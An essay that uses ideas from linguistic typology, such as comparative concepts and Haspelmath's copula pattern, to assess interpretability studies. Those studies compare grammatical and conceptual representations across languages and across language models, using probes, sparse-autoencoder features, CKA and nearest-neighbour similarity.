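Goodman invented the word "grue". In one version, an object is grue if someone first examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but if all emeralds are grue, the ones miners dig up in 2031 will be blue.

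A concept can be useful even if its definition looks odd. The blog post *Green emeralds grue diamonds* points out that energy looks odd too. Physicists calculate it by adding up terms for an object's height, speed, temperature and composition, yet it is one of the most useful quantities in science. Linguists could also easily coin a bad concept with a clear definition. Suppose that a "nerb" is a word for a thing in any language that linguists describe before 2030, and a word for an action in any other language. We could identify the nerbs of every language, but what we had learned about them by 2030 would be no guide to nerbs in languages described later.

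Spike (2020), in *Fifty shades of grue*, argues that comparison between languages should support induction. If generalisations reliably lead to predictions about individual languages and fit into causal explanations, he sees no need for a fundamental divide between descriptive categories and comparative concepts. His argument doesn't depend on an agreed list of shared categories, so Haspelmath's complaint that linguists have not agreed on one does not refute it. Spike points out that scientists make predictions using the categories of biology, and even of chemistry, although these are somewhat indeterminate.

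### Predicting where a language needs "be"

Some of the best evidence for Spike comes from Haspelmath's own work on word classes, which builds on Croft's. It starts from the meanings of words and asks which ones need a copula, a form like "be", when they say something about a subject:

| Type of word | English | Mandarin | Lillooet |
|---|---|---|---|
| object ("student") | copula | copula | none |
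| property ("big") | copula | none | none |
| action ("arrive") | none | none | none |

The three types are defined without reference to copulas, so a language could require a copula with any combination of them, which makes eight possible patterns. Only the three in the table seem to occur. Haspelmath knows of no language that requires a copula with action words, and earlier surveys found that languages with a copula for property words also have one for object words. So if a newly described language needs a copula for "big", we can predict that it has one for "student" and does not need one for "arrive".

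Haspelmath explains the pattern by frequency. Speakers mostly use action words to say what happened, property words to modify nouns, and object words to refer to things. Languages tend to leave these common uses unmarked and add a marker for the rarer ones.

Other labels are much less useful for predicting how a language treats words in other uses. In Tagalog, the word *ang* can come directly before "boatman", "kind" or "returned", to mean "the boatman", "the kind one" or "the one who returned", so some linguists have classed Tagalog as having no separate nouns and verbs. But Tagalog does not treat all these words alike as modifiers, since "father's house" and "small house" need different markers. Haspelmath finds no strong tendency for languages that merge the classes in one use to merge them in others, although he notes that nobody has the systematic counts to be sure.

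He can still defend the general category fallacy by saying that it concerns categories like the Lao Verb, while these predictions start from meaning. This defence is consistent but makes the fallacy much narrower than it first sounds. A comparative concept can support predictions about a language if linguists have found a reliable generalisation that uses it.

### Comparison as a source of hypotheses

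Himmelmann (2021) argues in *Against trivializing language description (and comparison)* that linguists cannot describe even one language well without comparing it with others. His example is Wooi, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, which can put a pronoun at the end of a noun phrase. "Markus hit John they" means that Markus hit John and his associates, so the pronoun was once analyzed as meaning "and associates". But "for Agus you" refers to Agus alone, and "old person they" means "the old people".

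Himmelmann looked for similar pronouns in other languages and listed twelve properties to check. Wooi has seven of them. For example, Wooi uses the pronouns with people's names, while neighbouring Biak does not. The label "pronominal article" helped him decide what to look for, but he still had to study Wooi to learn which properties it has. Haspelmath accepts that knowledge of other languages can help in this way, so Wooi is not really evidence against his view.

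Himmelmann's other, more damaging argument is that descriptive categories and comparative concepts must share properties, such as word order or reference to the future, or comparison would have no empirical content. Haspelmath is right that linguists define the two differently, but that does not make them incomparable.

### Kinds, populations and clusters

Reiner denies that comparative concepts are especially artificial, because she thinks people create all classes. For example, the same two animals can be classed as a cat and a fox or as two predators of birds. She also allows a category such as the Russian Dative to be an instance of several concepts at once. Her view is coherent, but people's choice of which groups to name doesn't determine how much each group lets them predict. We can predict much more about an animal from knowing that it is a fox than from knowing that it preys on birds.

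Croft rejects Reiner's picture for a different reason. He calls comparative concepts kinds, because their definitions mention only qualities that something could have in any place or time. He treats the English Adjective as a historical individual, more like a biological population, whose members belong together because of shared history. The distinction seems sound, but "kind" is weaker here than in "natural kind". "Predator of birds" is a kind in Croft's sense, so calling the comparative concept of an adjective a kind does not show that it supports many predictions.

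Spike also suggests that linguistic categories are clusters of properties that tend to occur together. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed this idea for biological species. Most foxes have four legs and a bushy tail, but a fox that loses a leg is still a fox. The properties keep occurring together because foxes inherit them from common ancestors. Croft objects that a cluster cannot define a kind, since some members lack some of the properties. This objection matters to a typologist who needs a yes-or-no answer for every language, but a prediction can be reliable even if it has exceptions.

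How far we can generalise depends on the cause. The categories of unrelated languages may have no direct causal connection, as Haspelmath says, but similar habits of speech can act on each language separately. Those habits give us reason to expect the copula pattern in a language that nobody has described yet, but not to expect other languages to form "tallish" by doubling "tall", as Lao does. They also don't explain why Halkomelem builds its diminutive verbs on the imperfective, a restriction that even Lillooet, in the same family, does not share. Lillooet speakers can turn "it rained" directly into "it drizzled".

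The test for a shared label is whether it predicts properties that do not follow from its definition. Researchers should name those properties before they look, because a search through hundreds of properties will turn up some that agree by chance. They should also check the properties in cases that were not used to write the definition. For example, two features in different models might meet a definition by responding to the same passages. If switching off either feature also changed its model's output in the same way, the label would have predicted something new.

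## A subject detector tested across 24 languages

English pronouns group S with A, and Basque nouns group S with O. *Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a language model trained on both languages also groups S differently in each. The model was multilingual BERT (mBERT), an early Google model that fills in missing words in text from many languages. It is small and weak by current standards, but the experiment's design is still worth copying because it trains a detector on cases that every language distinguishes, then tests it on cases that languages group differently.

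### Trained on A and O, tested on S

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes only on nouns from transitive sentences. For "the lawyer chased the dog", the probes learned to classify the hidden state for "lawyer" as A and the one for "dog" as O. They then tested the probes on S nouns, such as "lawyer" in "the lawyer laughed". Because the training data contained no S nouns and the probes could only output A or O, their outputs show whether S nouns are closer to A nouns or to O nouns.

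For each of the 24 languages, they used 1,012 A nouns and 1,012 O nouns, the most available in their Basque texts. They trained a separate probe for each language at each of mBERT's 13 layers, 312 in all. Each probe was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

In layers 7 to 10, most of the probes correctly classified more than 90% of A and O nouns in their own language. The probes usually classified S nouns as A, though less often than they did real A nouns. This gap was widest for Basque, Hindi and Urdu. Hindi and Urdu are split-ergative, meaning they group S with O only in some clauses, much as Nepali case marking does.

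Spelling could explain this result for Basque. A nouns in Basque end in *-k* and S nouns usually don't, so a probe that had only learned to detect the ending would call most S nouns O. Spelling doesn't as easily explain the next experiment, in which Papadimitriou and colleagues applied each probe, unchanged, to the other 23 languages. At layer 10, the probes still distinguished A from O correctly 82.61% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy exceeded 90% for some pairs of languages. English was not an especially good language to train or test on.

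The treatment of S also carried over to other languages. Probes trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu were more likely than the other probes to label S nouns in other languages as O, even in languages whose nouns have no ergative ending. The case system of the training language shifted the probability of answering A by an estimated 0.11.

This last result is weaker than it looks because the estimate covers only S nouns. A probe that classified foreign nouns as O too often, whatever their role, would produce the same shift. Within each language, Papadimitriou and colleagues dealt with this problem by measuring how close S was to A relative to O. The same comparison across languages would have been more convincing.

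### Two probes that agree on every A and O

A made-up example shows why the S nouns matter more than the 82.61%. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the verb agrees with the noun and −1 otherwise. The second is 1 if the noun has an ergative ending and −1 otherwise. In this language, agreement groups S with A, and case groups S with O. Probe P uses the first number, probe Q uses the second, and each classifies the noun as A if its number is positive.

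| Noun | Role | Hidden state | Probe P | Probe Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" in "the nurse woke the child" | A | (1, 1) | A | A |
| "child" in "the nurse woke the child" | O | (−1, −1) | O | O |
| "child" in "the child slept" | S | (1, −1) | A | O |
| "nurse" in "the nurse left" | S | (1, −1) | A | O |

The two numbers are always equal in transitive sentences, so nothing in the training data favours P over Q. Both score 100% on A and O nouns, and both could do the same in a second language. A researcher who looked only at that accuracy would conclude that they detect the same thing, even though they disagree about every S noun.

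A is by definition the more agent-like of the two arguments, so a probe that only detected agents would transfer well to any language. Accuracy on A and O is therefore weak evidence about whether languages share a subject category. Linguists disagree about which other arguments belong with A, and only the S nouns bear on that question.

The same holds for any label that researchers apply to two models. High average accuracy can hide a difference in where the two models draw the category's boundary. If two readings of the label classify 5% of the test items differently, two probes can disagree on all of those items and still agree on the other 95%. Researchers learn more if they work out in advance where the boundaries could differ and report those cases separately.

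### What the probes responded to

Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked at which nouns the probes tended to classify as A. In "the lawyer was chased by a cat", the lawyer is an ordinary English Subject, and the verb agrees with it. But the probes did not clearly classify such passive subjects either way, even in layers where they separated A and S from O well, so they were not detecting the English Subject.

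They also responded to meaning. A noun for a living thing was about 16 percentage points more likely to be classified as A than a noun for a lifeless thing in the same role. Nominative or ergative case added about 15 points, with the role held constant.

Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that mBERT represents subjecthood as a matter of degree, as many functional linguists think it is. That may be right, but the probes don't establish it. They were trained to separate A nouns (transitive subjects) from O nouns (transitive objects), and living things are presumably more common among A nouns. A probe would then use animacy to tell the two apart, even if mBERT also distinguished sharply between subjects and everything else. So the fuzziness could come from the probes' training examples rather than from mBERT. Dryer similarly said that grammatical relations in languages look fuzzy mainly when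 linguists fit many of them under one definition.

### Labels from Universal Dependencies

Papadimitriou and colleagues used Universal Dependencies to decide which nouns were A, O and S. Contributors to this project mark how the words in a sentence depend on one another, and by 2021 it covered 104 languages. *Simple Verbal Clauses*, a chapter of the project's guidelines, defines S and A as subjects and O as the object. In Basque, the plain noun in *gizona hil da* ("the man has died") and the ergative noun in "the storm has sunk the ship" are therefore both subjects.

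The project does not apply this rule everywhere. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) explains that annotators of Dyirbal treat O as the subject of a transitive clause, because relative clauses and joined sentences in Dyirbal group S with O. In Tagalog, the *ang*-phrase is always the subject, partly because this makes annotation easy and consistent. *Verbal Predication Constructions in Universal Dependencies* (Croft and Nivre, 2025) compares the scheme with what typologists know about these constructions, and finds that the scheme can represent all the major ones but that its guidelines are not completely coherent.

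The best thing about the design is that calling both S and A subjects could not have caused the probes to group them together. The probes' training data contained no S, and mBERT was trained on plain text without these labels.

The labels ensured that every language had an A class and an O class, picked out by the same rules. A noun counted as A if it was the subject of a verb that also had an object. These rules would have yielded no A nouns in Dyirbal, which was not among the 24 languages. Dyirbal's annotators give the subject of every transitive clause a variant of the passive label, and Papadimitriou and colleagues left out passive subjects.

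The S class is less clean than the other two. A subject counted as S whenever its verb had no object in the sentence. But Basque speakers can leave out an object because the verb already marks it. The subject is then still an A and keeps its ergative ending, but this rule would count it as S. A few Basque verbs without objects, such as "boil", also take an ergative subject. Both problems would make the Basque S nouns look more like A nouns than they should.

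### Why the ergative pattern was only partial

Even the Basque probes did not consistently label S as O, though they leaned further that way than most. Papadimitriou and colleagues suspect that mBERT learned a bias from its training text, most of which is in languages that group S with A. This fits with *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026), which tested models on the three main Georgian cases and found that they did worst on the ergative, the rarest of the three in text.

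They don't discuss another possible explanation. Basque case groups S with O, but other Basque constructions group S with A, so even a model that had learned Basque perfectly might put S somewhere in between. One ergative language and two split-ergative ones are too few to tell these explanations apart. Something besides ergativity also affected where the probes put S, because the Finnish and Estonian probes put it relatively far from A, and neither language is ergative.

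The experiment is also limited because all of the hidden states came from one model. Training the same weights on many languages at once favors reuse of what the model has learned. Because the weights are shared, a Basque probe can also take English hidden states as input without a transfer map. The experiment therefore compares languages within one model, and showing similar results between separately trained models would require separate evidence.

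### Grammatical features in Llama and Aya

Researchers have more recently looked for individual features that several languages share. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They took sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies and trained a separate probe for each grammatical concept in each language, such as past tense in French. They also trained an SAE on the hidden states of each model's middle layer.

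They then estimated how strongly each SAE feature influenced each probe, measured by how much the probe's score would change if the feature took its value from a contrasting sentence. For each probe they kept the 32 most influential features. For the same concept, two languages shared up to 50% of the features that appeared on either list, which is about 21 of the 32 on each. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender.

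Some of this overlap might come from general-purpose features that matter for any probe. To check, Brinkmann and colleagues compared the shared features for different concepts and found that they overlapped by 13.9% on average. Masculine gender and singular number overlapped most, at 40.6%, which makes sense because many words mark both at once ("he" is masculine and singular). So the 50% overlap for one concept is well above the average between different concepts, but not far above the highest.

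Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the Llama probes with features switched off. Without any of the features that were influential in at least two languages, the probes' average score fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered the score almost as much, to 64%. Some decline was expected, because the features had been chosen for their influence on the probes. But the procedure did not guarantee that such a small, widely shared group would account for most of the effect.

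Brinkmann and colleagues trained the SAEs mostly on English text, which may have exaggerated how much the languages share features. A feature that responded only to Hebrew, for example, would have had little chance of getting an entry in the dictionary. They tested the Llama SAE in other languages by replacing the model's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions. The model kept 93% of its predictive performance in English and 81% in Chinese, measured against a baseline with no hidden states. The dictionary worked fairly well, but what it missed could be specific to each language.

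The steering results are a different kind of evidence, because nobody had selected the features for their effect on the model's own writing. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while forcing a single feature to an unusually high or low value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and strong settings sometimes produced nonsense.

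Some features that strongly influenced a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote. So probing and steering can give different results even within a single model.

None of these tests included cases where the categories of two languages have different boundaries. Such cases are easy to find for gender. The word for "moon", for example, is masculine in German (*der Mond*) and feminine in French (*la lune*). If a "masculine" feature responded to the German word but not the French one, it would be tracking the grammar of each language. If it responded to both or neither, it would be tracking something else, perhaps the meaning. The example sentences Brinkmann and colleagues give for steering gender are about people, such as Sarah and "she" or Louis and *il*. Grammatical gender usually matches a person's own gender, so these sentences cannot distinguish the two possibilities, just as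 A and O could not distinguish probes P and Q.

### Hindi in the Latin alphabet

A feature could also respond to only one writing system. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied units (single neurons or SAE features) that are active mainly in one language, using four Llama and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters. They listed these units for each language, then rewrote the same sentences in the Latin alphabet and listed the units again.

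The two lists for Hindi had little in common, though they should have been much the same if the units responded to the language itself. Across languages with other scripts, the units on both lists typically made up less than 30% of all the units on either list. The rewritten text did not activate the units for English either. Shuffling the words of each sentence made much less difference. In languages with distinctive scripts, such as Japanese and Thai, the overlap often stayed above 70% even though the shuffling had destroyed the syntax. The larger models could translate the rewritten sentences fairly well, so a failure to understand them does not fully explain the low overlap.

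Verma and colleagues present their findings as complementing those of Brinkmann and colleagues, although the title sounds like a refutation. The two studies looked at different things, because Verma and colleagues selected units that were active mainly in one language, which excludes the features that many languages share. Script is clearly not a complete barrier to grammatical features. The gender feature mattered in 15 languages, but at most about ten of the 23 languages both have grammatical gender and use the Latin alphabet, so some of the 15 must use another script.

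Verma and colleagues also found that the neurons that appeared on both the original and the rewritten lists carried the most information about a language's family and grammar. We would expect this if models handle spelling and grammar partly in different places. We could test this directly by checking whether the gender feature still responds to Hindi written in Latin letters.

### Models trained on one language each

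All of these models learned their languages together, so the sharing could be a product of joint training. Training a separate model on each language avoids this problem. The Goldfish models are small models trained this way for 350 languages, with the same design and training budget but no text, vocabulary or weights in common.

Zhou and Salhan propose to train SAEs on the Goldfish models and match the features by how they respond to translations of the same sentences. They plan to repeat the matching after scrambling the order of one model's sentences, so that the translations no longer line up and any agreement would be due to chance. They expect the universal features to include ones for punctuation, numerals and the marks that divide up a text. Finding these would be a real but modest result, since many writing systems share such marks. A feature that separated A from O in both Basque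 and English would be much more interesting, especially if it handled S differently in each.

*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* compares the Goldfish models' hidden states as a whole rather than single features. The hidden states for translated sentences were more alike than the models' shared design alone would explain. The similarity was greater for models with more training data and for more closely related languages. Joint training is therefore not the only source of similarity, but an overall similarity score doesn't show which grammatical categories, if any, the models share.

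*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed evidence for one task. It compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a Chinese model of the same design and size. Both models had to complete short texts. In one, Susan and Mary go to a bar, and the next sentence breaks off after "Susan gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.5% of the time, and the Chinese model did so 84.5% of the time.

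Zhang and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another. They replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on an altered sentence and measured how much the answer changed. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found heads that detect the repeated name, heads that turn attention away from it, and heads that copy the remaining name. The Chinese model had all three kinds.

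Head numbers have no common meaning across two models, so Zhang and colleagues could only compare what the heads do. Each job description is therefore a comparative concept that a head in either model can match. In this case, the descriptions were also useful for prediction. Someone who knew only how GPT-2 does the task would have been right about the main steps in the Chinese model, which had learned none of GPT-2's English, but wrong about one detail. GPT-2 has heads that lower the scores of the names. The Chinese model lacks these and instead has a different kind of head, which takes information directly from the heads that detect the repetition and lowers the score of the repeated name.

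It is less clear whether the two models share anything grammatical. The task is called indirect object identification, but a model can solve it by picking the name that has appeared only once. Two models could easily learn this trick separately, because it works in any language that repeats names. The trick fails on a prompt such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Mary was thirsty, so Susan gave a drink to", where both names have appeared twice and the recipient is still Mary. If the same heads found the answer here in both models, that would be much stronger evidence that the models share a way of finding the recipient.

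## Overall similarity scores and fixed lists of concepts

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a Chinese model one attention head at a time, on one small task. Comparing whole models this way would take far too long, so researchers also use two quicker methods that don't require matching individual parts. One gives a single score for how similar two models' hidden states are. The other takes a fixed list of concepts and measures how each model handles each one, much as a typologist applies one definition of "adjective" to both English and Lao.

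### Comparing distances instead of axes

The axes of two models do not correspond, but we can run the same texts through both and check whether texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, does this for all pairs of texts at once. Let X be a table of model A's hidden states with one row per text, and Y the same for model B. After subtracting the average of each column,

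CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent recipe that is easier to picture. For each model, multiply the hidden states of every pair of texts, as we did with w · h, and write the results in a square table. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating a model's space doesn't change its table, so two models whose hidden states differ only by a rotation score exactly 1.

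The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores most of the distances. For each text i, we find the k texts closest to it in model A, N_A(i), and the k closest in model B, N_B(i). Then

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

which is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Here is a made-up case with four words, k = 1, and hidden states of a single number:

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Same? |
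|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog | dog | yes |
| dog | 1 | 2 | cat | car | no |
| car | 3 | 3 | bus | dog | no |
| bus | 4 | 7 | car | car | yes |

Two of the four words keep their neighbour, so the score is 0.5. Guessing would give 1/3 on average, because each word has three possible neighbours. CKA for the same numbers is 0.87, which is high because the overall layout is similar, even though B puts "dog" next to "car".

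The two measures can also disagree about real models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ordinary text-predicting models with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions. The three were more similar to each other than to FLAN-T5 by CKA, but not by the neighbour score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that each measure tests one relation among the texts, and that what two models share is the set of tests they pass together. In Haspelmath's terms, a high score means that two models match the analyst's definition of "similar".

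### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such scores. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ, and even when one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and large enough models recover the reality that produces them.

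Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then computed the neighbour score with k = 10. Language models that predicted text better had neighbours more like those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with each other, and the ones that solved more tasks were more alike.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to end up with the same representation. Every additional task rules out some ways of representing the data, larger models are more likely to find the best of those that remain, and training favours simple solutions. Dryer similarly appeals to common pressures on unrelated grammars, but thinks the resulting categories are still different.

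The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16. On average, the two models agreed on fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether 0.16 is strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain. They chose the neighbour score after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA also counts how far apart a model puts unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. That is reasonable, but the evidence for convergence therefore depended on one definition of similarity from the start.

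### Correcting for chance and for small samples

Raw scores can also rise with model size when nothing is shared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. First, the CKA score expected by chance grows as the hidden state gets longer relative to the number of items, so wider models look more alike. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer one gives 768 pairs, and the highest score will be high partly by luck.

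Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, repeat the entire procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and they conclude that the convergence seen in overall layout came mostly from model size. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore replace the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

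Even this may overstate the similarity. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ten nearest of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, which is not very close. For a photo of a car, they may just be other vehicles. With millions of items, a vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items and kept k at 10, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead kept k at 1% of the collection, the score hardly changed. Image and text models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

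Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. The trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the models' similarity to vision models levelled off, but it partly continued on the kinds of language tests that Huh and colleagues had used.

These results weaken the claim that images and text lead to one representation, but they are less relevant to comparisons between two language models. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection for pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, the score stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models from several families also ordered the distances between captions within a category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The starting point for moving a detector between language models is therefore much better than the drop to 0.008 suggests.

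Models' representations of different languages also show broad agreement with local variation. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) explains this pattern using artificial languages that share upper-level rules but differ in lower-level ones. Models trained on such data should represent translations similarly, especially between closely related languages, while keeping some structure specific to each language.

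### Why similar distances leave the boundary open

Suppose two models place five requests, from harmless to dangerous, at exactly the same positions, 1 to 5. Model A's later layers produce a refusal for anything above 3.5, and model B's for anything above 2.5. CKA and the neighbour score are both 1, but only model B refuses the third request. The refusal threshold depends on the weights applied to the hidden states, and neither score includes those weights. Similarly, probes P and Q in the previous section used the same hidden states but gave different answers for every S noun.

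A high score is more useful to someone who has already chosen how to divide the texts. If two spaces have the same layout, we can rotate A's probe into B's space and it will divide the texts in the same way. But we cannot infer that B uses that division for anything.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models with similar hidden states also give similar answers. They ran models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared every pair among 14 of the smaller models. Average CKA was higher on problems where the two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

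This shows that models with a high raw CKA don't necessarily give the same answer. It is weaker evidence that models are more alike when they disagree, because the two sets of problems differ in size and raw CKA tends to be higher on smaller sets. Usama and Chang's comparison of hard and easy problems is fairer because the two groups are similar in size (201 and 224 problems). CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the easy ones. If models became alike by being right about the world, we would expect higher CKA on the easy problems, which Usama and Chang did find in maths.

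They also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models were least alike in the layers closest to their answers, where a difference in boundaries would matter most for behaviour. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity CKA measures may therefore come from similar designs processing the same text, or from chance, rather than from what the models learned.

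### A fixed list for two code models

A single score also cannot show which concepts two models have in common. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) instead listed 58 concepts from the programming language Python and 57 from Rust, and measured each in the same way in two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Python's "for" loop, which repeats an instruction for each item in a collection, is a category of Python, as the Russian Dative is a category of Russian. But its definition doesn't refer to either model, so it can serve as a comparative concept for models.

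The measurement has three steps:

1. Write many prompts that contain a "for" loop and vary everything else, then record which neurons are active on all of them. Call this set A.
2. Write prompts in which the word "for" appears without being a loop, for example in a comment, and find the set B in the same way.
3. Calculate the share of A that is not in B.

If 200 neurons are active for every loop and 150 of them are also active for the word alone, the other 50 give a share of 50/200, or 0.25. Wilam calls this share the concept fraction. It lets us compare the two models without pairing up their neurons.

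The two models largely agreed on which concepts had a high fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the fraction peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, for both languages. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for how they organise it. A probe trained at one layer of Qwen therefore should not be used at the same layer of DeepSeek without a new search for the best layer.

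The agreement on "what" is less impressive than it sounds, because both models saw the same keywords in the same prompts, and that alone could make their rankings similar. Wilam explains the concept fraction mostly by how ambiguous a keyword is. For example, the word "for" is common in ordinary comments, so fewer neurons can be specific to the loop. The models also differ in a way the correlation doesn't show. In Qwen, Python keywords that stand alone, such as "import" and "break", had an average fraction of 0.314, compared with 0.090 for constructs such as loops. In DeepSeek the averages were 0.144 and 0.151. Python's built-in functions, which make up more than half of the list, clearly come last in both models.

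Some of the disagreement about "where" could also come from how activity is measured. Wilam counts a neuron as active in either model if the absolute value of its output exceeds 0.5. If one model's outputs are generally larger, more of its neurons will pass this cut-off for that reason alone. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron passed. A cut-off set relative to each model's typical output would be a useful check.

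Wilam also tested whether the neurons matter by switching them off, but only in Qwen and only for Python. For four concepts, including "import" and "while", switching off the neurons clearly hurt Qwen's predictions more when the concept was present than when only the word was, and more than switching off random neurons did. The results for two other concepts were borderline, and "break" failed the test. Without the same test in DeepSeek, we don't know whether a high fraction there means the neurons have the same function.

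### Twelve grammatical features in 43 models

Wilam's list records how much of a model is devoted to each concept. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, a paper they have since updated with newer models, instead used a list to explain the distances that CKA only compares. They generated about 7,700 sentences with relative clauses and described each by 12 features, such as tense and the type of relative clause. For any two sentences, let d be the list of their differences, with 0 for tense if both have the same tense and 1 if not. They then looked for a table of weights W such that

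√(dᵀ W d)

ranks the pairs of sentences as closely as possible to the way a model's hidden states rank them by distance.

To find out how much a feature matters, they shuffled its values and measured how much worse the ranking became. They call the 12 results for a layer its linguistic signature. Two models can have similar signatures even if their hidden states differ in length and layout.

They did this for 43 models from 10 families, including some that are not transformers. Release date was the best predictor of which models had similar signatures, followed by family. The broad type of design contributed little. For example, a layer of the transformer Pythia-6.9B was most similar to one in the much smaller Mamba-790M, which is not a transformer. The type of relative clause mattered most in both layers, but was barely reflected in a layer at a similar depth in Qwen3-4B, a transformer closer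 in size to Pythia.

Unlike a single score, this method shows what a similarity consists of, and researchers can also measure how much the list leaves unexplained. In the middle layers, the 12 features reproduced the ranking of distances with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7, but in the first and last layers the correlation was only about 0.2. Two models with identical signatures could still differ in ways the features don't capture.

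### What a fixed list cannot show

Jalouzot and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on properties outside their list. Wilam's method needs a keyword that can also appear without its usual function, so he had to leave out constructs without a keyword and the symbols that Rust uses for ownership. His list therefore only partly covers Rust's system for managing memory, which is the language's most distinctive part. Typologists run the same risk when a definition covers only what their method can find in every language.

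A list can also split one of a model's own categories in two. Suppose a model has one feature for both threats and insults, but the analyst lists them separately. The results would show that both concepts are present, as they would for a second model with a separate feature for each.

Fine-grained lists reduce this problem because we can see which items group together. Haspelmath's copula table allowed this because it listed three types of word separately. Similarly, Wilam found that nine type-related Rust keywords share many neurons in Qwen, although they belong to four syntactic categories and he had not listed "type system" as an item. He did not detect the group in DeepSeek, but he reports this comparison for layer 14, long after DeepSeek's concept fraction peaks, so the group might exist in an earlier layer.

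Grouping can still depend on a threshold. Python defines functions with "def" and Rust with "fn". The two keywords shared 15% of their neurons in DeepSeek and 4% in Qwen. Wilam requires 10%, so by his definition only DeepSeek has a common concept of defining a function. The models would agree if the threshold were 3%, where both have the concept, or 20%, where neither does.

A researcher who doesn't want to choose the concepts in advance can match the features of separately trained SAEs or train one dictionary on several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching pairs up only a minority of the features.

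### Related languages and related models

All of these studies treat agreement among many models as evidence, but it is weaker evidence if the models are not independent. Typologists face the same problem when comparing languages and call it Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that languages may share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor or borrowed it from neighbours. If ten languages have the same two features and eight of them descend from one parent, the combination may have arisen only three times.

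Typologists disagree about how far they can remove these effects. In *Reporting cross-linguistic frequencies*, a mailing-list exchange, Haspelmath (2025) calls it absolutely necessary to control for family and contact. To explain the goal, he imagines a hundred unrelated languages that have long existed on isolated islands. Juergen Bohnemeyer objected that such languages would still carry traces of lost ancestors, and that a language without any contact in its whole history may never have existed. The objection doesn't refute Haspelmath, who meant the islands only as an illustration, but it does show that typologists have little of the evidence they would like.

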